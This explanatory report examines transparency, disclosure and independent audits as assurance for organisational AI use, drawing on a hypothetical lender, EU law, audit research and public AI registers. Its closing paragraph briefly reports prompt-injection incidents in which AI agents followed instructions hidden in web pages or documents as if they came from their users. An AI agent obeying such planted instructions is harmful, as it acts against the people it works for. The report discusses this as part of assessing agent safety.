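# Transparency and independent audits as assurance for AI used inside organisations

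## What assurance means when an organisation uses AI

Assurance means using evidence to give people who rely on a system justified confidence in a stated claim about it. The term comes from accountancy. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), a guide from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the British ministry in charge of AI policy, describes AI assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating a system's trustworthiness. It uses "justified trust" only for trust based on reliable evidence. People can also trust a bad system or avoid a good one. Organisations that use AI mostly rely on two tools for assurance, transparency and audits. Transparency means making information about a system available to a named audience. In an audit, someone examines a system or an organisation against criteria fixed in advance and reports a conclusion.

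### Who has to rely on the system, and what they can see

A hypothetical consumer lender buys software that reads loan applications and recommends approval, refusal or review by a human underwriter. The supplier built it on a language model rented from a larger company. The lender's staff adapt the software by writing instructions that describe the lender's credit policy, connecting it to the customer database and choosing the score below which an underwriter must open the file. A few weeks later, it is sorting several thousand applications a month.

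The supplier is the provider, the organisation that builds or sells the AI system. The lender is the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the EU AI Act's longer definitions, under which a provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider knows how it designed the product and how it performed in tests before the sale. Unless the lender tells it, the provider does not know what instructions the lender wrote or how often underwriters overrule a recommendation. It may also know little more than its customers do about the rented model that the product runs on.

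The lender is in roughly the opposite position. It can see its own settings, staff and logs, and after a year or two it learns which borrowers defaulted, though never whether the people it refused would have repaid. But it depends on the provider for information about how the product works internally. The EU AI Act will set a minimum for what providers must disclose about high-risk uses, including credit scoring. The European Commission's *Article 13* text requires instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy, the arrangements for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. The instructions must cover performance on particular groups of people only "when appropriate". These requirements are not yet binding. Legislators have postponed compliance with the high-risk rules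 to late 2027 or 2028, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels research centre.

Adapting a bought tool can also change who the provider is. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, a deployer takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes another system so that it becomes high-risk. A lender that bought a general office assistant and set it to scoring loan applicants would become a provider. The original supplier must then give the new provider technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow enough access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A firm that ignores such a restriction therefore takes on the provider's duties without this right to the supplier's documents.

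Everyone else has less information. The lender's board sees what management reports to it, a financial regulator sees what the firm files and anything else it has the power and staff to request, and an applicant sees one letter. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Act's duties on deployers include telling people when high-risk AI plays a part in decisions about them, and telling workers and their representatives before using such systems in the workplace. But an applicant who knows that AI played a part still does not know how it treated other people with the same income and debts, so she cannot tell whether her refusal was unfair. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026), a paper that argues for independent certification, states that developers and deployers have no standard way to demonstrate trustworthy performance, and that buyers, regulators and investors cannot consistently reward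 it.

### The parts of assurance

Accountants have set out what must be in place before one party's word about another is worth relying on. The *International Framework for Assurance Engagements* (2022), republished by the Malaysian accountancy institute (MIA), starts with three parties. A responsible party answers for what is being examined. An assessor (called a "practitioner" in the framework) gathers evidence and states a conclusion. An intended user relies on that conclusion.

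Who fills these roles depends on the question. If the lender wants to know whether the provider's accuracy figures are correct, the provider is the responsible party and the lender is the user, which is how ICAEW, the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, normally treats an outsourced service. If the board wants to know whether management keeps the tool within the credit policy, management is the responsible party and the board is the user. ICAEW's *The five elements* counts that as a three-party relationship even though only one organisation besides the assessor takes part. The rules require at least one user other than the responsible party; without one, only the people already running the system would gain confidence.

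The subject matter, for AI in use, is the system as deployed, meaning the model together with its settings, data, connected software and human users in one organisation. The assessor has to define the scope, which is the set of systems, versions, uses, sites and dates that the work covers. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from the international standards body ISO, likewise includes locations, organisational units, processes and the time period in an audit's scope. The version and dates need particular care with AI, because the provider may update the model, or the lender may change its instructions, the week after the assessor leaves. The scope can also be too narrow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that develop the most capable models, holds that an audit of a downstream firm is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the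 underlying model. A lender cannot arrange that by itself, but it can at least have the assessor record that the rented model was outside the scope.

Criteria are the standards the assessor judges against, which may be a law, a published standard or the organisation's own claims. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) asks for conditions that an auditor can verify or observe, and that allow an unambiguous opinion on whether the system meets them. "The tool is fair" is too vague to qualify. A criterion such as "underwriters who re-read a random sample of refusals, without seeing the recommendation, overturn no more than 5 per cent of them, for men and for women alike" would come closer, though the right percentage is debatable. Many criteria concern controls, which are the rules, steps or technical measures that should prevent or catch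 a failure, such as the underwriter's compulsory review of low-scoring files.

Assurance also requires evidence and a written conclusion from the assessor. The strength of the conclusion depends on the evidence. The conclusion also distinguishes assurance from consulting, which the accountants' rules exclude. A consultant who helps the lender repair its tool may well do more good than an assessor would, but doesn't give anyone outside the project a finding to rely on.

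### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a standard vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, sorts checks by who makes them. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself or its own product, as when the provider tests its loan tool before selling it. In a second-party check, the examiner has a user's interest in the thing being checked, as when the lender tests the tool before buying it. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of the provider and has no user's interest, as when an independent laboratory tests the tool. The lender's internal audit is still first-party if a consultant carries it out on the lender's behalf and under its control.

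Sources differ on who counts as a third party in borderline cases. The ISO/IEC vocabulary lists consumer-protection regulators among the bodies that make second-party checks, because they represent users' interests, while ISO classes statutory and regulatory audits as third-party. Regulators count as third parties in what follows, which fits the ordinary idea of an outsider with no stake in the result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, in which a third party is anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that could include the lender's own internal auditors, so it is worth asking what a seller of "third-party assurance" means by the term. Specialist outside firms are still a relatively small part of the British assurance market, according to the UK government's *Trusted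 third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025).

### Audit and the terms around it

Several other activities produce information about an AI system, and people often call them audits.

| Term | What it is | Example at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An examination against criteria fixed in advance, ending in a reported conclusion | An outside firm compares six months of refusals with the written credit policy and reports whether they comply |
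| Evaluation | Measurement or analysis of a system's properties, with or without a pass mark | Staff run 1,000 old applications through the tool and count how often it agrees with the original underwriter |
| Certification | A third party's formal statement that something meets specified requirements | A certification body attests that the lender's way of managing AI meets a published standard |
| Impact assessment | A forecast of whom a system could affect, and how | Before launch, the lender works out which groups of applicants might lose access to credit |
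| Monitoring | Continued observation of a system in use | A weekly chart shows refusal rates by region, with an alert if one jumps |
| Explainability | The means of showing why a system produced a particular output | A note on each file names the factors that weighed most in the recommendation |

An auditor may draw on any of the others for evidence, so the categories differ more in purpose than in technique. Lam and colleagues distinguish audits from impact assessments by their results. An audit must reach a determination that others can act on, such as pass or fail, while an impact assessment produces something open-ended, such as a ranked list of risks. A well-known example of an impact assessment is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The federal directive on automated decisions requires departments to complete it and to publish the results for high-impact systems, according to Krantz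 and Jonker's summary for IBM, *What is an AI audit?* (2025).

The meanings of "audit" and "assurance" are disputed. Kim and colleagues, who designed and tried out an assurance procedure, distinguish the two by scope, timing and purpose. In their sense, audits examine a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and are punitive, identifying what is wrong and which rules the system breaks. Assurance also covers the process behind those outcomes and continues throughout the system's life. It is constructive, with assessors working alongside the people responsible to reduce risks. On this view, an audit is one large part of assurance.

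They say that they borrow this contrast from business accounting, but the rules that MIA reproduces distinguish the two terms differently. Under those rules, an audit is the stronger of two permitted kinds of assurance engagement on historical financial information. The definition does not depend on tone, and continuous work with a client to improve a system looks rather like the consulting that the rules leave out.

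Other writers on AI use "audit" for nearly everything that Kim and colleagues call assurance. *Frontier AI Auditing* applies it to the examination of systems and company practices throughout development and deployment. Lam and colleagues combine the two terms as "assurance audits". Like Kim and colleagues, the UK government uses "assurance" as the broader term and treats auditing as one specialism within the assurance profession. Unlike them, it attaches no punitive meaning to "audit".

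This report follows the British usage, in which assurance is the aim and an audit is one means to it. An audit may examine how an organisation manages a system, what the system does, or both. It may take place before or after launch, once or every quarter, and it is still an audit whether the auditor is stern or helpful. Kim and colleagues use "assurance" to mean what this report would call a repeated audit of both management and system behaviour, with advice attached.

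### Two kinds of evidence

Process evidence, such as policies, records, interviews and minutes, is evidence of how people built, approved and manage a system. If the lender's credit committee met in March to approve the loan tool, the minutes of that meeting are process evidence.

Behavioural evidence shows what the system does, and comes from tests, logs of real use or measured outcomes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) collected such evidence on a task that a public body might give to AI, sorting 1,200 questions that MPs had put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Yorke ran a single, now old model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in eight set-ups that a sensible organisation could have chosen, which differed, for instance, in whether the prompt included worked examples and whether it asked for reasoning as well as a label. Measured against human coders' labels, the set-ups had similar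 accuracy, between 68.2 and 70.3 per cent, but at least two of them gave different answers on 24.3 per cent of the questions.

Some of that is noise. When Yorke ran one set-up five times with nothing changed, 5.4 per cent of the questions switched topic at least once. (The repeats came about five months after the main runs, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.) Much of the rest presumably comes from differences between the set-ups, which are the sort of choice the lender's staff made when they wrote their own instructions for the loan tool. Even if the provider reports its test results honestly, they come from a somewhat different system from the one the lender is running.

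## The argument for relying on transparency and audits

The case for putting transparency and independent audits at the centre of assurance has six premises.

1. People who rely on an AI system usually cannot judge its quality themselves, often not even after using it.
2. Providers and deployers know more about the system, and they gain from favourable claims.
3. Their unsupported word is therefore weak evidence.
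4. Disclosure makes their claims specific enough to check.
5. A competent check by an outsider makes a true claim more credible than a false one.
6. Organisations that expect a check behave better.

The first three premises are hard to dispute where a tool can have faults that its users never see. There is much less evidence for the sixth. Even if all six are true, liability, licensing, state testing or insurance might serve the same purpose better.

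### Why a supplier's word is weak evidence

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side of a deal knows more about quality than the other. *A Market for Lemons?* (2024) restates the classic example, the economist George Akerlof's used-car market. Dealers know when an engine is starting to fail, but buyers do not. Because buyers cannot tell a good car from a defective one (a "lemon"), dealers in bad cars may drive out dealers in good ones until only lemons are for sale.

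The same thing could happen to the consumer lender shopping for loan software. Suppose a good tool is worth £100,000 a year to the lender and a bad one £20,000. A good tool costs its supplier £70,000 a year to provide, since careful testing and clean data are expensive, while a bad one costs £10,000. If half the tools on sale are good and the lender cannot tell which, a tool is worth £60,000 to it on average, so it will pay no more than that. Suppliers of good tools cannot cover their costs at this price, so they leave the market. The lender realises that only bad tools remain and offers at most £20,000. Any price between £70,000 and £100,000 would have suited both the lender and a good supplier, but no such sale takes place.

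The result depends on the mix of tools. If a share *g* of the tools is good, the average tool is worth £20,000 + £80,000 × *g*, which reaches £70,000 when *g* is 62.5 per cent. Above that share the good suppliers stay, but in effect they subsidise the bad ones.

This arithmetic assumes that the lender learns nothing from trials, other customers or its own records, which is unfair to business buyers. If the software crashes or runs slowly, the lender will notice within a week. But some qualities, which economists call credence qualities, stay hidden even after use. The loan tool's rate of wrongful refusals is an example. *AI Certification* (2021) adds "Potemkin attributes", which outsiders cannot identify without inside information. Whether a provider deleted customer records as promised might be one.

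Even prompt feedback can teach people little about which AI systems are reliable. In *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), 330 online participants each faced 30 decisions about loan applications, skin images and hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems, some good (right 90 per cent of the time) and some lemons (right about 15 per cent of the time). One group saw only the systems' names and learned after every decision whether it had been correct. Their estimates of how many systems were lemons hardly improved, and they chose lemons about as often as chance would predict. However, the experimenters replaced the pool of systems after each decision, so participants couldn't find a good system and stay with it, whereas a lender can, at least until the next update.

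Economists also have an objection to the claim that sellers gain from hiding things, which they call unravelling. If suppliers can easily prove quality, the best will do so out of self-interest. Buyers will then think worse of those who stay silent, so the next best will provide proof too, and so on until only the worst keep quiet. In practice, according to the research that Erlei and colleagues review, this process often stops early because sellers disclose selectively or hide bad news in complicated disclosures.

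Unravelling, in which sellers disclose because buyers assume the worst of silence, seems to have barely started in veterinary AI. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (Brundage, 2026) scored the public documentation of 71 commercial products on a 25-point scale covering data, validation, safety and usability. The average score was 6.4 per cent. The products may still be good, and their makers may show more to customers who ask, but saying little in public evidently does them little harm. Unravelling seems to go further where customers can insist on disclosure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on what they disclose, and the three highest scorers all sell mainly to other businesses.

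A supplier's unsupported claim is evidence only to the extent that suppliers for whom it is false are less likely to make it. If good and bad suppliers alike advertise 95 per cent accuracy, the figure should not change the lender's opinion. A supplier can make its claim more credible without an auditor by making a false claim expensive for itself, for instance by offering a refund if the tool underperforms. Such guarantees are a serious alternative to audits for faults that buyers notice. They do much less for credence qualities, because a lender that does not know it has lost creditworthy applicants will not ask for a refund.

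A legal duty to report does not remove the problem either. Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that doubts about the data online platforms report on themselves have led to sustained calls for someone to verify it.

### From a claim to a check

Disclosure can be useful even when it is incomplete. It supports the argument mainly by providing a claim that somebody could show to be false, such as the earlier one that underwriters re-reading refusals would overturn no more than 5 per cent of them.

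Erlei and colleagues gave a second group of participants an accuracy score for each system but no information about the quality of its training data. A third of the lemons had the same high score as the good systems, because they did well in tests but badly in use. Each correct decision earned 30 coins, so a good system earned an average of 27 coins per decision and a lemon 4.5. When six systems in ten were lemons, a system chosen at random earned an average of 13.5, less than the 16.5 that the experimenters expected people to earn unaided. Ruling out the four low-scoring lemons left four good systems and two lemons, which raised the average to 19.5.

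Participants used the scores, and in that condition they earned about 24 coins more per ten decisions than people who saw no scores. When nine systems in ten were lemons, the scores made no significant difference. Even with full information, participants who could identify the one good system with certainty gave it only 58 per cent of their decisions.

The experimenters made sure every score was true, but a real supplier chooses what to measure and how. In 2018 IBM reported that its face-analysis software misclassified the gender of 3.46 per cent of darker-skinned women. Two outside researchers, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, measured 16.97 per cent later that year. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score above 99 per cent. Its figure was flattering, but specific enough for the researchers to compare with their own and work out why the two differed.

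An independent audit makes a claim more credible because a false claim is less likely to pass than a true one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the tool complies, and asks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Suppose the claim is that at most 5 per cent of a tool's refusals are wrong. An auditor has underwriters re-read 200 randomly chosen refusals, having decided beforehand to reject the claim if they overturn 16 or more. If the true rate is exactly 5 per cent, the auditor will wrongly reject the claim about 4 per cent of the time. If it is 10 per cent, the auditor will wrongly let the claim stand about 14 per cent of the time. A tool with the 5 per cent rate is therefore nearly seven times as likely to pass as one with the 10 per cent rate. A buyer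 who had thought the two rates equally likely should, after a pass, be about 87 per cent confident that the tool meets the claim.

An auditor who presumes compliance will seldom find enough evidence in a sample of 20 refusals to reject that presumption, which suits the supplier. If the auditor presumed non-compliance instead, the burden of proof would fall on the supplier.

None of this helps if the auditor would have passed the tool anyway. If the auditor only confirms that the supplier has a written policy on wrongful refusals, both tools may pass every time, and the buyer should stay at 50 per cent. Something like this seems to have happened under the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. They must also assess and reduce the risks that their services, including their recommendation algorithms, pose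 to society. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all nineteen reports from the first round and found that, for this duty, auditors mostly checked whether the platform had documented a process and linked the risks it listed to countermeasures. Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found that the methods were inconsistent across the reports and that none was advanced enough to assess complex algorithmic behaviour. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) repeats a warning about "audit-washing", in which powerful organisations use audits to look accountable without being so.

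A defender can answer that the premise covers only competent checks, and that these checks did not competently test what the algorithms did. That is fair, but it limits the argument to audits that test the claim people rely on. It also raises the original difficulty again, because a customer who cannot judge an AI tool may also be unable to judge an audit of it.

### Whether audits change what organisations do

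Expecting a competent check can clearly change how organisations behave in some settings. Factories in Gujarat cut their pollution after an experiment changed how environmental auditors were chosen, paid and checked. The best-known evidence about AI comes from the face-analysis software that IBM and others sold.

In 2017 Buolamwini and a colleague, Timnit Gebru, tested how well products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ classified the gender of people in photographs. They sent the results to the companies that December and named the companies publicly in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, and published the comparison in 2019. Error rates for darker-skinned women, which had been the highest of any group in every product, fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates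 between the best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++ and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. The repeat test also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, and their products misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women.

This is good evidence that the audit had an effect, but it doesn't prove how large the effect was. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The named companies improved mainly for the people the audit had shown they were failing, but those were also the people for whom they had the most room to improve.

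The companies may also have fixed little more than they had to. Later tests in *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which both had by then faced public audits. The paper suggests that external audits may push companies to correct only the tasks that have been publicly tested. Twitter's response to criticism of its image cropping is harder to dismiss as a narrow fix. It stopped using an algorithm that cropped most image previews after both outside researchers and its own staff found that it favoured white faces, according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025).

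Cases like these are unusual. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultancies. Only some of these audits led to a consequence such as a redesign, a fine or a ban. Journalists had the most effect. For example, their investigations helped to end the use of an algorithm for allocating liver transplants that favoured rich, urban patients.

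Birhane and colleagues attribute the difference more to what auditors do beyond measurement than to technique or timing. Academics often published a finding of bias without saying what a particular company should change. Journalists and campaigners tended to name a target and work with the people it had harmed, and campaigners often went to court. Regulators could issue fines. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly hard to trace. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit and later announced changes, but only after a formal complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission.

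This review probably understates the effect of private audits, since a company that quietly fixes a fault after a confidential report leaves nothing for reviewers to find. It may overstate the effect of journalism, because it covered two of the most prominent outlets. Even so, the review makes it hard to believe that a finding is usually enough by itself.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. Between the first two rounds of EU platform audits, negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 per cent and fully positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent, according to KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026). KPMG, which audits some of the platforms itself, calls this steady improvement. But four more platforms joined the second round, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, so the two rounds cover different sets of platforms.

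It is also unclear what a negative opinion measures. Google (2025), replying to its own audit, objected that a negative opinion can reflect how a company documents compliance, an isolated event or a fault already fixed. If so, some of the improvement may be only in how companies document compliance.

A company can also get rid of a bad opinion by changing its auditor. In the first round, FTI Consulting was the only auditor to give a platform negative opinions on its handling of risks to society. That platform, the social network X, declined to carry out the recommendations, saying that they might conflict with the outcome of a European Commission investigation. X then hired BDO, whose industry group advises auditors to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating, and BDO withheld them. KPMG's three categories add up to 100 per cent, so its count seems to leave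 out withheld opinions, which would make moves like X's look like progress.

Public scoring of AI developers has had a similarly uneven record. The average score in the index by Wan and colleagues rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators. In 2025 it fell to about 40, partly because the index changed its indicators and added companies, but also because some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously disclosed. Five of the largest developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one.

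Better evidence would require auditors to return to the same systems, but most audits are still one-off, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). More frequent checks might not be enough either. In the economic model in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, a firm that has been caught and punished can redesign a harmful practice so that the regulator has to detect it again. Until the regulator's investment passes a certain threshold in this model, extra monitoring can add to its workload without reducing the harm.

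### Liability, licensing, state testing and insurance

Lawmakers are now weighing several of the alternatives. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes American proposals that range from audits of particular uses to a government body that would approve AI systems before release. It warns that a badly designed scheme could protect AI companies more than people, and says New York City's audit law for hiring tools was probably too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. MLex (2026) reported that California's governor approved two bills on third-party audits and independent assessments in September 2026, while federal legislation was stalled.

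Liability is the alternative least dependent on audits. If people can sue over harm caused by an AI system, its deployer has a reason to be careful even if nobody inspects the system. A court can also order a company to hand over its logs, so the victim may not need an auditor's report. This works well for a customer who can see that an AI error made her bill wrong and knows whom to blame, but badly for an applicant who cannot tell that her refusal was unfair. Liability could therefore replace audits for visible, traceable harms if the defendant can pay, but not for the hidden faults that make buyers and applicants need assurance. It also does not help a board decide whether to start using a tool.

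Licensing, which forbids use without official permission, depends on audits or something very like them, because officials need grounds for granting permission. Cen and Alur describe a related arrangement in the EU AI Act, under which high-risk systems must undergo "conformity assessments" before they reach the market. Either the provider or an outside body carries these out, depending on the case. Licensing adds a consequence to the audit, because a system that fails cannot go on sale. Most of the audits that Birhane and colleagues reviewed carried no comparable consequence.

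State testing could replace private auditors. It would still be a form of auditing, since the regulator would test a system against fixed criteria and report a conclusion, but the supplier would no longer choose the examiner. According to Cen and Alur, American carmakers are already subject to a mixture of government and independent checks. One federal agency enforces safety standards, another audits the fuel-economy figures that manufacturers must disclose, and independent testers check other claims made to win customers.

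One difficulty for AI is that governments may lack the expertise, staff or speed this work needs, and *Frontier AI Auditing* favours private auditors partly to avoid relying entirely on them. AI tools also differ from cars, because two cars of the same model are nearly identical, whereas the same loan tool may behave differently at two lenders. A government laboratory could test the provider's product, but it would struggle to test every deployment.

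An insurer loses its own money if it misjudges a risk, which an auditor usually does not. It can price frequent, small losses from past claims with little need for inspection. But a new AI tool that changes with every update has little useful claims history, so an insurer would probably want test results or an audit before covering it. *Frontier AI Auditing* names insurers among those who need ways to verify that promised safeguards exist. It also urges governments to resolve insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. Until that happens, it is hard to know how much cover will be available. Premiums also reflect only the losses that the insurer expects to pay, so a lender with an unfair tool may pay no more for insurance than a lender with a fair one if wrongly refused applicants never find out and never sue.

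## Transparency: what is disclosed, to whom, and what it shows

"Transparency" can mean disclosing any of five things: whether an organisation uses an AI system, how its makers built it, how well it performs, what it has done, and why it gave a particular output. An organisation can disclose one of these without disclosing the others. For example, the consumer lender could tell every applicant that AI played a part in the decision but publish nothing about how often the tool is wrong.

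| Subject of the disclosure | Usual form | Who can use it, and for what | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a system is in use | Inventory, public register, notice to an individual | Journalists, legislators and affected people can ask questions or object | That the list is complete, or that the system works |
| How its makers built it | Model card, description of the training data | A buyer's technical staff can rule out a tool that learned from unsuitable data | How it behaves with the buyer's own settings and customers |
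| How well it performs | Published test results | Buyers can compare products, and researchers can try to repeat the tests | How it performs on cases unlike those in the tests |
| What it did | Logs, incident reports | The deployer's staff or a regulator can reconstruct a failure | Whether the recorded behaviour was acceptable, or what went unrecorded |
| Why it gave one output | Explanation of a decision | The person affected can correct a wrong fact or appeal | How the system treated everybody else |

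### Inventories, registers and notices

Much of the evidence about the first kind of disclosure comes from public bodies, because some governments require them to list their AI. New York City's Local Law 35 requires agencies to report on their algorithmic tools every year. A tool must be reported only if it uses machine learning or a similar method, helps to make or carry out policy decisions, and materially affects the public through those decisions. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before. The 86 tools come from 19 of the 58 agencies that took part.

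An entry can be quite informative. The city's child-protection agency describes a model that ranks open investigations by the likelihood of severe harm to a child. Its quality-assurance staff can review only about 3,000 of some 50,000 investigations a year, and the model helps them choose which ones. A council member could use this entry to ask whether the extra reviews fall mostly on certain neighbourhoods. The agency reports testing the model on 205,241 past observations, but the entry gives no test result, so a reader cannot tell how often the top-ranked cases turned out to be serious.

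The other 39 agencies reported no tools. A zero could mean that an agency has no AI, that its AI fails one of the three criteria, or that nobody reported it. Agencies certify their own compliance, and the technology office had no way to verify every submission independently, according to an October 2024 council hearing covered in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). An official from the office nevertheless put compliance at 100 per cent for all four years, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on agency compliance and changes in reporting methodology* (2024). That figure is presumably the share of agencies that filed a report, since nobody knew how many tools they should have listed.

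New York State's Comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, criticised this reliance on self-reporting in August 2026, when his office followed up on its 2023 audit of New York City's AI governance. The 2023 audit had examined a sample of agencies, including the police and the education department. The follow-up found that the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no consistent citywide standards, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. Smart Cities Dive reported that the city had only partially carried out each of the three 2023 recommendations and had not yet set requirements for approving tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

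In reply, a city spokesperson pointed to the record number of tools in that year's report. This doesn't really answer the criticism, because if agencies are adopting AI faster than they report it, the list can grow while covering a smaller share of the tools in use.

The state government has had similar trouble with its own list. Its first inventory, published in December 2025, contained 19 programs from 13 of roughly 100 agencies, and carried a warning that the state's technology office had not independently validated the entries. *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026) compared the inventory with contract records and earlier publicity. The inventory included two tools from the Department of Motor Vehicles but left out the facial recognition that the department has used against fraud since 2010. Two agencies had contracts for the same threat-monitoring software, but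 the inventory listed only one as a user.

Britain has a public register built on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a template for describing what a tool does and how it affects decisions. The government launched the standard in 2021 and made it mandatory across central government in 2024. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports that the register held 59 records by May 2025, 53 of them less than a year old. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the total has since reached 125 and that departments met a target of publishing records for every relevant tool they had identified by March 2025.

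So the mandate seems to have worked much better than the voluntary scheme, though compliance was not automatic. The official responsible for getting departments to use the standard told the Open Government Partnership that agreeing to something in a meeting did not mean that teams would immediately submit their records. The government mainly uses funding to get teams to comply. *Government Departments* (Murray, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, explains that a team requesting a budget for a relevant tool must commit to publishing a record before it receives the funds. This requirement presumably has less effect on tools that need no new money.

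The same answer confirmed that no single mandatory system counts every AI tool in use across British government. Without such a count, meeting the target shows that departments published what they had found, but not how much they missed. Comparing a register with purchasing records, as Zou did, takes little effort and finds some of the gaps, but it will miss tools that staff built themselves and features that a supplier added to software the organisation already had.

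A notice gives an individual the kind of information that a register gives the public. Here too, the supplier and the customer may each leave the duty to the other. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in other software with limited human involvement. For 21 of them, it found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI. Suppliers of agents for businesses generally left it to the customer to tell people.

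### Model cards and published test results

Most of what buyers can read about how a model works comes from its developer. The usual document is a model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 to describe a model's intended uses, training data, test results and limitations. In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang, Rajani and colleagues analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. They least often completed the section on environmental impact and the two that buyers need most, on limitations and evaluation.

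Large companies also leave gaps in what they disclose. The 2025 Stanford index by Wan and colleagues scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the data, labour and computing power used to build the model, 30 on the model itself and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers scored every item independently, agreeing 89.4 per cent of the time, and each company could then respond. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Midjourney and xAI each scored 14.

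Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, earned no points for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture, although many of them publish a model card or technical report. Six also disclosed no protocol for numbering and retiring versions. This omission matters more to a deployer, because if the lender cannot tell which version of a model its loan tool runs on, it cannot tell whether last year's test results still apply.

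Twelve of the 13 companies published scores from tests of their models' capabilities, but only two supplied the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. A model trained on the questions can score well by reproducing memorised answers, so a buyer needs this information to know whether a high-scoring model will do as well on new cases. Only four companies tested for risks before release and published the results at release.

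A strong model card may also contain little information about a product built on the model. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of their 30 agents, using public documents and correspondence with developers. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries, and 135 of those gaps were among the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Agents for businesses had the most gaps, with 66 per cent of their entries on these topics empty. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card (a longer document similar to a model card) that covered the agent itself rather than just the underlying model.

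HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested the security of Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. The disclosure is therefore of little use to customers, who cannot tell from it what the tester tried or found.

An empty entry means that the researchers found no public information, so the supplier may have done the work and shown it only to customers. A filled entry can also mislead, because both indexes measure whether a company has disclosed something, not whether the product behaves as described. An index of this kind would probably have given IBM credit for publishing its flattering face-analysis figure in 2018. On some of Wan and colleagues' indicators, a company can earn the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. That is reasonable in a measure of openness, but it is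 another reason not to treat the score as a measure of quality.

### Logs, incident reports and explanations

Logs are the most direct record of what a system did. They are mainly useful to the deployer and to a regulator or court that can demand them. The deployer's staff can, for example, trace a mistaken refund back to the message that prompted it. Suppliers vary widely in what they record for their customers. In Staufer and colleagues' index, ten of the 30 agents provided detailed records of their actions along with visible reasoning, and six showed only summarised reasoning. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a limit.

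Incident reports cover only the logged cases in which something went wrong and somebody noticed. Eight of the 30 agents had known incidents or reported security concerns. Several involved prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in a web page or document and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Anthropic's Claude Code was one of the eight, and it was the only agent with information in all eight safety categories. A short list of incidents can mean that a product is safe, or that few people have looked for problems and nobody has published what they found.

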